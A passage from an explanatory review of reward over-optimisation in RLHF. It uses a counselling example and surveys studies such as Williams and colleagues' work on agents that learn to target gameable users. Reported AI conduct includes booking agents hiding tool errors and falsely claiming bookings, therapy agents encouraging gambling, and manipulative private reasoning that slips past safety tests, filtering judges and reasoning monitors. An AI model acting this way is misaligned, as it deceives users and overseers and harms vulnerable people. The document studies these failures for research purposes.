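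Both teams measured the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second possible gap, between the labels and what people want, which their experiments could not capture. Reward mismatch is the second kind of gap, so more ratings from the client with the watch would not raise the peak of 6.51 or delay the decline.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning lowered a legal model's accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test examples. The model got 141 answers wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

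The decline began early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 examples fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. This approximate figure may not be on the same scale as Gao and colleagues' values, but it is a reason not to treat a small divergence as evidence of safety.

### Adding several rewards together

When developers combine several signals, as OpenAI does, the reward is typically a weighted sum:

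$$r=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_kr_k.$$

Training then depends on the gap in this total between approval and exploration. Suppose a developer weights the client's rating at 0.6 and the supervisor's score at 0.4. Approval scores 2 points higher than exploration on the client's rating and 7 points lower on the supervisor's score, so the gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 7 = −1.6, which favours exploration. At β = 1, the mean professional score reaches 8.69.

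The developer now adds a model that predicts thumbs-up reactions and scores approval 10, exploration 5 and the brush-off 1. The developer gives it half of the total weight and halves the old weights. The gap becomes 0.5 × (−1.6) + 0.5 × 5 = 1.7 in favour of approval, and the professional score at β = 1 drops to 5.33. The safeguard is as accurate as before, but its weight has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2. Any weight above about 24% for the new signal would have reversed the ranking. OpenAI has blamed this kind of dilution for the ChatGPT update it withdrew.

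A new signal can weaken a safeguard even if it scores all three replies equally. With half of the total weight, it would halve the gap, from −1.6 to −0.8, and exploration would be 11 times as likely as approval instead of 25 times. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β. The signals' scales also matter. If the supervisor's score ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, a weight of 0.4 would give it a tenth of the influence.

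Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. For replies that approve of the watch at β = 1, the penalty would be about 2.57 points. Approval would stay at 10%, exploration would rise to 89%, and the mean professional score would be 8.22 instead of 4.81. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect the unwanted replies, and the researchers warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

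### What a stronger penalty or early stopping can do

For the watch, the best β is about 3.3. The developer needs some professional scores as well as the client's ratings to find this value, because the ratings keep rising as β falls.

Even a fairly small sample of scored replies could be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

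Each Δ is a change in mean reward, and ρ and the σ's are the correlation and standard deviations under the starting policy. The χ² divergence is another measure of how far the policy has moved. For the watch, the formula guarantees a professional gain of at least 0.36 at both β = 5 and β = 2, where the real gains are 0.54 and 0.40. At β = 1 it allows a loss of up to 1.25, and the real loss is 1.09. If a supervisor scored a random sample of the starting model's replies, the developer could estimate ρ and use it to judge roughly how far training could safely go.

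Stopping early has a similar effect to a stronger penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty merely made it stop moving sooner. Karwowski and colleagues devised a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, but because the rule has to be conservative, it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average.

Penalising a model for moving away from its starting behaviour can prevent serious damage. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a weak reward model and used a stronger one as the true reward. The starting model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The χ² penalty is much larger than the KL penalty for replies that the starting model would almost never give.

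Their simulation of insulin dosing shows that small changes at each step can add up over a long interaction. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and a policy could stay close to the starting policy at each dose while still letting the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The best KL penalty on individual doses left the true reward at −73.4, slightly worse than the starting policy's −72.6. Penalising changes in the states the policy reached and the actions it took over time raised the true reward to −47.6. A counselling agent might similarly change each reply only slightly but still lead the client into a very different conversation.

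A strong penalty also has drawbacks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that keeping the policy near its starting point keeps the reward accurate but limits what the policy can learn. *ARMOR* (2026) found that an extreme KL penalty holds back all changes, improvements as well as errors. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some recent training for reasoning drops the penalty. The paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the reward, and recommends correcting the reward instead.

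The watch example supports that advice. When the client's ratings are the reward, no value of β raises the probability of exploration above 62.5%. If the supervisor's scores were the reward, training with β = 1 would raise it to 99.8%.

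## Immediate ratings and later outcomes

A developer who has no supervisor's scores could ask the client with the watch for a rating a month later. By then the client would know whether they still enjoyed the watch and whether they missed the savings. On the evening of the conversation they can only guess, and the agent's reply influences their guess. An agent trained on immediate ratings can therefore earn more reward by making the purchase sound better than it is.

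### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the value a user expects after a conversation from the value the user is likely to get. Let EU(s, z) be the user's expected utility, meaning the discounted total of everything good and bad that follows, when the world is in state s and the user is in state of mind z. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[EU(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}[EU(s,z)].$$

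Here b is what the user believes about the world after the conversation. P_W comes from a world model, a program that predicts what is true and what will happen. The agent can raise the foresight value just by changing the user's beliefs. If the world model does not use the conversation, the agent can change the hindsight value only by changing what the user does next.

Suppose the watch is worth 5 points to the client if they are still glad of it after a month and −10 if they regret it, while not buying is worth 0. If the real chance of being glad is 30%, buying is worth −5.5 on average. An approving reply might persuade the client that the chance is 90%, which makes the foresight value of buying 3.5. The client would then rate the reply highly and buy the watch. With the correct 30% in the world model, the hindsight value would be −5.5, so a reward based on it would be higher for a reply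 that led the client not to buy.

### Training a shopping adviser

Liang and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chooses between three products or buys nothing. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each product, though some entries are unspecified. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and, as judge, compared the service at two shops. Each training set had 10,000 such comparisons.

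Under immediate feedback, the judge compared the shops as soon as the conversations and purchase decisions were over. Under partial hindsight, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature. The researchers scored the customer's true utility separately:

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature}\\ p_{\min}/p_{\text{paid}} & \text{if the product has it,}\end{cases}$$

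where p_min is the lowest price of any product with the feature. In one test, two televisions had 8K resolution, at 1,438 and 1,860 dollars. Buying the cheaper one would score 1 and the dearer one 0.77.

In the results below, the adviser is Llama-2-7B, a small model. Ratings run from −1 to 1. PPO is the algorithm used in RLVER. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

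| Training | Feedback | Mean rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. On average, customers would have been better off buying nothing. In the television test, an adviser trained on immediate feedback claimed that a third set, at 1,010 dollars, also had 8K resolution, although the adviser's table gave no resolution for that set, and the customer bought it. The adviser trained with hindsight named the two suitable sets and recommended the cheaper one.

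The researchers repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, using Llama-3-8B. Training on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while training with hindsight raised utility. Training on shopping also affected unrelated tasks. On a test of spotting made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, and was 58% after training with hindsight.

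### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 online participants shop with one of two advisers, both based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service right after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

The first ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the adviser trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. A company that surveyed customers only at the end of the chat would have seen no reason to prefer the hindsight-trained adviser, which did better on the other measures. Its second rating was 3.71, compared with 2.65 for the adviser trained on immediate feedback. Its true utility was 0.43, compared with −0.16, and its regret rate, which depended on whether buyers chose to return the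 product, was 23%, compared with 64%.

The participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers had given them the requirement. Their purchases were unusually easy to judge in hindsight, because the only question was whether the television had 8K resolution. A client looking back on buying the watch would have to weigh pleasure against lost savings, and might be reluctant to admit a mistake.

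### How accurate the simulated outcomes must be

Developers cannot collect better ratings by letting thousands of clients spend their savings, so they would have to simulate the outcomes. A simulation can be wrong and still rank the choices correctly. In the watch example, a world model that put the chance of being glad at 50% would value buying at −2.5, still below the 0 for not buying. It would favour buying only if its estimate exceeded two thirds. The agent had led the client to a less accurate estimate of 90%.

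Liang and colleagues argue that this independence matters more than accuracy, because an adviser has no incentive to distort predictions it cannot influence. They tested this by simulating outcomes with the adviser's own small model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger world model and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

But the agent can still learn to exploit an error that it cannot influence. If the world model consistently underestimated how much people regret buying luxuries, training would favour replies that led clients to buy them. This is again over-optimisation, with the world model's predictions as the flawed measure.

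Counselling also makes it harder to keep the world model separate from the conversation. What a shopper says to a chatbot does not change a television's resolution, but a counselling conversation is supposed to change how the client copes afterwards. A world model without the conversation as input would therefore miss much of the benefit. If the conversation is included, reassuring language that misleads the client might also distort the model's predictions.

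Hindsight also has to extend far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees N steps of what follows, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount per step and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. As a share of the largest possible difference between two policies, this is γ^(N+1). With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a rating after 30 days could miss up to 73% of that difference, and a rating after a year up to 2.5%. These are worst cases, but they cover only the cost of stopping early. A simulation adds errors of its own, which may grow as it predicts further ahead.

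### Raters who see only part of the work

Ratings can also mislead when the relevant facts already exist but the rater cannot see them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a theory of this case. A rater who sees only the observations O(s) from a sequence of events s has to form a belief B about what really happened. If G is the true value of a sequence, the rater judges it by

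$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}[G(s')],$$

and training on the ratings maximises G_obs instead of G.

Lang, Foote and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and not attempting it is worth 0. A rater who sees no message, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, values the result at −1. The agent therefore gains 4 points by hiding a failure instead of showing it. They call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent gets better ratings than a truly optimal policy would and makes the rater overestimate its work by more. Williams and colleagues observed something similar in a simulated booking assistant.

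An agent may also put too much effort into proving that it did well, which the researchers call overjustification. If the rater suspects a silent agent of skipping steps, the agent may produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole supervision meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's. A counselling agent might similarly use up a session explaining its reasoning to the client.

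Lang, Foote and colleagues consider a policy that gets the best ratings but is not truly best. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same observations, this policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that does not get the best ratings.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could partly correct for those beliefs. In four small simulated tests, this correction led to the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. It failed in a case where a successful installation looked the same to raters with or without hidden errors, so their ratings could not show how much they would mind the hiding. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) identifies when this ambiguity disappears, but notes that developers cannot model people's beliefs precisely. In a human study,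 *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that raters' preferences depended on what they thought the agent could do, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs.

Hindsight helps with hidden facts only if the outcome reveals them. In a failure reported by Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two machines had, at 950 and 770 dollars. The adviser trained with partial hindsight described the 950-dollar machine as the only suitable one. The customer bought it and would have found that it met the requirement, but would not have learned about the cheaper machine. The purchase scores 0.81 under the utility rule, which is fairly good, but the customer overpaid by 180 dollars.

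### Convincing people who are short of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on ratings makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers with access to the story had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which used two reward models for the story task and two simple tests for the programming task.

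Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the stories and by 14.3 points for the programs, but correctness hardly changed. When the models from before and after training were both wrong, evaluators accepted the trained model's answers more often. Acceptance of these wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other for the stories, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. The trained models invented more plausible evidence for their answers and wrote tangled programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

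A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on how much this shows about ordinary training. They examined the code and found that the training process had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. With full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing-information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

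*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that truncation is common in training software and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

The critique undermines the claim that standard training on annotators' ratings produces misleading models, since a developer would normally give the model the text it is asked about. But the evaluators accepted more wrong answers, and the conditions that led to this are more common in counselling than in reading comprehension. An agent advising on the watch may not know the client's income or debts, and the client may not know what good counselling looks like. Training that cannot make the advice more accurate can still make it more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept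 that optimising users' feedback, rather than annotators', creates incentives to mislead.

### Practice scores and exam scores

Education researchers can compare an immediate result with a later one on the same material. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, students reviewed a mathematics topic with their teacher, practised problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

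The researchers assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only books and notes. Some also had GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. The table adds each tutor's estimated effect to the average score of the classes without AI, on a scale from 0 to 1.

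| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

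Students most often asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Even so, Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower exam scores mainly to students relying on it instead of working through the problems, and less to its mistakes.

In this experiment, a reward based on practice scores would have ranked GPT Base above books and notes, even though students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam than those who used books and notes. It would also have greatly overstated the benefit of GPT Tutor. The experiment is not evidence that reinforcement learning makes a tutor worse, because nobody trained these tutors on students' ratings.

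Later research shows that students can use AI while studying without learning less. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. They also enjoyed the work more, so in this experiment the more enjoyable way of studying also led to more learning.

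The effect of AI depended on how students used it. Those who had AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but the advantage was gone when they wrote unaided a week later. Students chose how to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this result. A reward based on the first essay would still favor an AI tutor that writes students' essays for them.

Results also vary with the design of the tutor. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and Eedi with 165 UK pupils, those helped by a model adapted for teaching solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better results in supervised exams among 7,200 students whose instructors had designed the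 AI tools. By contrast, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments in which AI help improved performance in mathematics and reading but reduced persistence and performance once it was removed. Developers therefore need to test students later, without AI help, to find out whether a tutor has improved or harmed their learning.

### Longer horizons and influence over the user

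Several researchers want to reward later outcomes more generally. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should train for people's long-term well-being instead of their immediate preferences. *Position* (2026) makes a similar case and explains that few developers do this because comparisons from a single session are easy to collect, while long-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals.

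The main objection is that a longer horizon gives an agent more reason to change the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system cannot make someone addicted in a single step but could shift them towards addiction over many. According to *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), recommender systems that optimise long-term engagement are bound to develop policies that exploit changes in users' preferences. A short horizon can prevent this because such changes are too slow for the system to detect.

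This objection applies less to RLHS than to an agent that stays in contact with the user. The shopping adviser speaks only before the purchase, and the customer's requirement never changes. The judge sees what happens after the purchase, but the adviser has no further chance to influence the customer. An agent that talked to the customer every day for a month, and was rewarded for their satisfaction at the end, could use those conversations to persuade them that the watch had been a good buy.

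*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the example of a system that selects content to get clicks. The system has an incentive to change the user's opinions only if the content influences those opinions and the changed opinions affect the system's reward. A designer can remove the incentive by rewarding the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, provided that the prediction does not include the effect of changing them.

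In the watch example, this would mean judging the agent by what the client wanted at the start. That might work well if the client had come to build up savings. But if they only wanted permission to buy the watch, the agent would have no reason to help them reconsider, which is much of a counsellor's job. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats this as a general difficulty, since some changes in what people want are legitimate and it is unclear whether their earlier or later preferences should count.

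*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting an agent's influence on a person's preferences instead of removing it. The method compares how those preferences develop under the agent with how they would develop under a baseline, such as minimal intervention, and caps both the total shift and the shift in any one step. If each conversation raised the client's liking for luxury purchases by 0.2 points, thirty conversations would raise it by 6 points. A total limit of 2 points would stop the change after ten conversations. The developer would have to measure preferences and estimate what the client would have wanted without the agent. A limit based only on the size of the change would also restrict a client's growing wish to save.

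The seriousness of the risk depends largely on what the later reward measures. A tutor rewarded for closed-book exam results has an incentive to influence its students mostly by teaching them mathematics. An agent rewarded for a client's later satisfaction can succeed by lowering the client's expectations. Developers of counselling agents would therefore do better to include outcomes that the agent cannot talk the client into reporting, such as whether the client still has the savings they had planned to keep.

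## Agents that learn to exploit susceptible users

Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if an agent can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means. They found that training on simulated ratings can produce agents that identify gameable users and treat them differently from others. For example, if an agent approves of the watch, one client might thank it while another might resent the bad advice. An agent that could tell them apart would get the best ratings by approving of the watch with the first client and exploring the issue with the second.

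### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues built four environments and divided them into 28 narrower settings. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice.

| Environment | Settings | Turns | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 12, including gambling, violence and overspending | 1 | A user tempted by a harmful habit writes to a therapy chatbot |
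| Booking-assistance | 4: flights, hotels, restaurants and events | 2 | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error |
| Action-advice | 8, including smoking and skipping medication | 2 | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful |
| Political-questions | 4, from socialist to alt-right | 1 | A user asks a question that reveals their politics |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rated the replies in the user's place, except in action-advice, where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini. They prompted the rating model to predict the score from 1 to 10 that the user would give the latest reply. For overspending, the prompt described a gameable user as someone who "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and other users as wanting the chatbot to tell them not to. The prompt also stated that users hate replies that feel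 scripted or refuse to engage, so such replies would score badly with both kinds of user. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each.

The agent was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each training round, the researchers simulated thousands of conversations, then labelled the highest-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. Because the labels depend on rank, some conversations get a thumbs-up even when every reply is acceptable, and with gameable users these tend to be the most indulgent. The researchers trained the agent until its ratings levelled off, then examined the highest-rated version, the one a developer would probably release.

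### What the agents learned

In the first experiments, every user was gameable. Before training, the agent behaved well except for some lapses in the action-advice environment. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four environments and grew more extreme as training continued.

In therapy-talk, the agent began to encourage harmful habits and stopped mentioning their consequences. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medicines from work, selling them and replacing them after a win. The trained agent called the plan clever. In political-questions, the agent had often agreed with users before training, and afterwards it agreed with even their most extreme views, including support for political violence.

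The booking agent learned to hide errors because users gave lower ratings when it mentioned them. Sometimes it claimed to have made a booking when it had not. At other times it suggested that the trip was a bad idea, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. Lang, Foote and colleagues describe this kind of concealment in theoretical work.

In Action-advice, the agent could earn a high rating less directly. After the agent's first reply, a second model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the action, and the simulation drew the user's decision from that estimate. Users who went ahead reported enjoying it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The agent learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to act. When a transplant patient was considering skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, the agent told them to trust their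 gut.

Some of this behaviour carried over to tasks outside the training. For example, the agent trained on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings. Training three Gemma-2 models from Google, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also increased harmful behaviour. A different training method, which copied only the best conversations, gave similar results but more slowly and less reliably.

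### Why 2% of users is enough

In a further experiment with therapy-talk, Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others. The agent received notes from earlier conversations that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the rest appropriately.

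To illustrate the difference, the researchers wrote two almost identical cases about a man who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes about him described him as independent, the agent offered to help him explore the causes of his anger, but when they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose approval earns 5 points more than exploration from a gameable user and 5 points less from anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, approving for everyone changes the mean rating by

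$$0.02\times 5-0.98\times 5=-4.8,$$

while approving only for the gameable users changes it by

$$0.02\times 5=+0.1.$$

A gain of 0.1 is small, but the agent gives up nothing to get it. The penalised objective treats each prompt separately, so the share of gameable users does not affect the best reply to any given user. Suppose the agent initially approves 10% of the time and explores 90% of the time, and can tell which users are gameable. At β = 1, the optimal policy approves 94% of the time for gameable users and less than 0.1% of the time for the others.

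The share of gameable users affects how many examples the agent can learn from. Williams and colleagues think the number of these examples is what matters, since a language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training text mentions the city. If 2% of a company's million rated conversations were with gameable users, the agent would have 20,000 examples.

The agent also needs a way to recognise gameable users, and the notes about gullible users gave it a very strong cue. Approving whenever a cue appears gains points on average only if the cue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest, because the rest outnumber them 49 to 1. Suppose a cue appears with 90% of gameable users. If it also appears with 1% of the others, about 65% of the users who show it are gameable, and approving gains points on average. If it appears with 5% of the others, only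 27% are gameable, and approving loses points on average.

Williams and colleagues tried weaker cues with an even mix of gameable and other users. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red or blue. The agent learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the agent more careful at first. Another version removed the notes and left only subtle differences in the opening message. One gameable user, for instance, had just been promoted, had a high credit card balance and wanted a luxury watch. The agent struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

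In the hardest version, both groups opened with the same messages, so the agent could identify gameable users only from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. With the 5-point gains and losses above, this behaviour raises the mean rating when the groups are equal in size, but would lower it by about 0.9 if only 2% of users were gameable. Williams and colleagues expect the rates of harmful behaviour to change with the mix of users, and accordingly write in the published paper that targeting depends partly on how easily the agent can identify susceptible users. The result for 2% therefore applies best to products that keep detailed notes on their users.

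### Why averages and standard tests miss the harm

A developer who looked only at averages might think targeted training had improved the agent. The table continues the example with β = 1, using the supervisor's scores of 2 for approval and 9 for exploration.

| Users | Approval before | Approval after | Professional score before | Professional score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameable (2%) | 10% | 94% | 8.3 | 2.4 |
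| Others (98%) | 10% | under 0.1% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| All | 10% | 2% | 8.3 | 8.9 |

Approval becomes rarer overall and the mean professional score rises, although the agent now gives bad advice to almost every gameable user. Reading a sample of conversations would help reveal this only if the sample were large. A random hundred conversations would include two gameable users on average, with a 13% chance of including none.

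Williams and colleagues ran their trained agents through three public tests. Two measured sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. One checked whether a user's stated opinion changed the agent's answers to quiz questions, and the other checked whether the agent praised a poem, argument or solution more when the user claimed to like it. The third test measured how often the agent completed sentences with toxic language. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

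| Agent | Quiz answers | Praise | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The agent that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better on the tests than before training. The tests contained no notes about a gullible user, so they never presented the cue that triggered the harmful replies. They also measured different faults, such as using toxic language or changing an answer to a quiz question. An agent can lie about a hotel booking or warmly encourage a gambler without doing either.

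Adding users' notes to the test prompts might reveal more. When a reader of their online summary suggested this, Williams and colleagues replied that they would expect much higher sycophancy and toxicity scores, but that such tests would probably catch only some of the harm. Developers can also have a language model review conversations like those used in training. This worked fairly well for therapy-talk and political-questions, where the harm was obvious, but less well for the other two environments. An outside evaluator would need access to the developer's training conversations to run such a review.

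### Safety data and a filtering judge

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, probably because the safety examples involved other prompts and gameable users still rewarded approval.

The added data improved the test results. The therapy agent trained with it scored 0.06 and 0.24 for sycophancy and 0.04 for toxicity, all better than the original model's scores, but it still encouraged harmful habits. A developer who relied on these tests would have considered it the safest of the agents.

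The second approach used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each update. Williams and colleagues tried a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles and a harm score with a strict cut-off. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case, and the benefits of different versions did not add up when combined.

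Filtering failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the agent learned to produce them anyway. Among the conversations that passed, slightly more indulgent replies still earned higher ratings, and the agent became more indulgent than any example it had trained on. The judge eventually rejected almost all of the therapy agent's conversations, so a developer watching the rejection rate could at least stop training when it began to climb.

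In booking-assistance, the judge missed the problem even though it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The agent stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but had worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the agent agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never realise that this advice had covered up an error.

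In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024), one of the study's two lead researchers, compares filtering to whack-a-mole, because removing one kind of manipulation leaves the incentive in place and another kind may appear that is harder to detect. A listener asked whether developers could train a model to spot gameable users and leave them out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the agent could sometimes name the traits that made a user gameable, but had not worked out the details. Such a screen would have to be very accurate, since one that caught 90% of the 20,000 gameable conversations in the earlier example would still miss 2,000.

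Reading the agent's reasoning was also an unreliable safeguard. Williams and colleagues told an agent trained with 10% gameable users to write out its private reasoning before each reply. In that reasoning, the agent almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and the reasoning almost never led it to change course. One user wanted a handbag that cost more than a month's rent. The agent described her in its reasoning as someone who sought validation for impulsive purchases, and added, "I'll use this to my advantage". It then told her she absolutely needed the bag.

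Such openly manipulative reasoning was less common than sincere-sounding claims about the user's welfare, so a monitor that searched for stated bad intentions would miss most cases. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply. They also repeatedly instructed the agent to explain its motives, which may have led it to write reasoning it otherwise would not have.

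### Objections to the experiment

The researchers wrote the harmful preference into the rating prompt, so the experiment can show how an agent responds to gameable users, but not how many such users exist or how consistently they reward bad advice. Other details were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in action-advice always turned out to be enjoyable. The researchers even told the booking agent that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, although they also told it not to invent ticket information.

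Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the design are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. The 2% result supports this, because manipulation could emerge even if only a small minority of real users resembled the simulated ones. But real ratings are much sparser and noisier than a score for every reply, and the experiments do not show how many gameable users an agent would need to encounter to learn manipulation from such ratings.

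The models were small by current standards. The researchers argue that imperfect feedback causes the manipulation, so better training methods should make manipulative strategies easier to find. The Gemma results make it unlikely that the effect was limited to one model, but they cannot show how a much larger model with stronger safety training would respond.

Conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. This prediction matters for counselling, where a client may talk to the same agent for months.

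No real users took part in the study. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing such agents to collect ratings would be expensive and could be unethical in these settings. They instead cite the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, which used human evaluators. A later critique of that experiment's training set-up makes it weaker support than it seemed in 2024.

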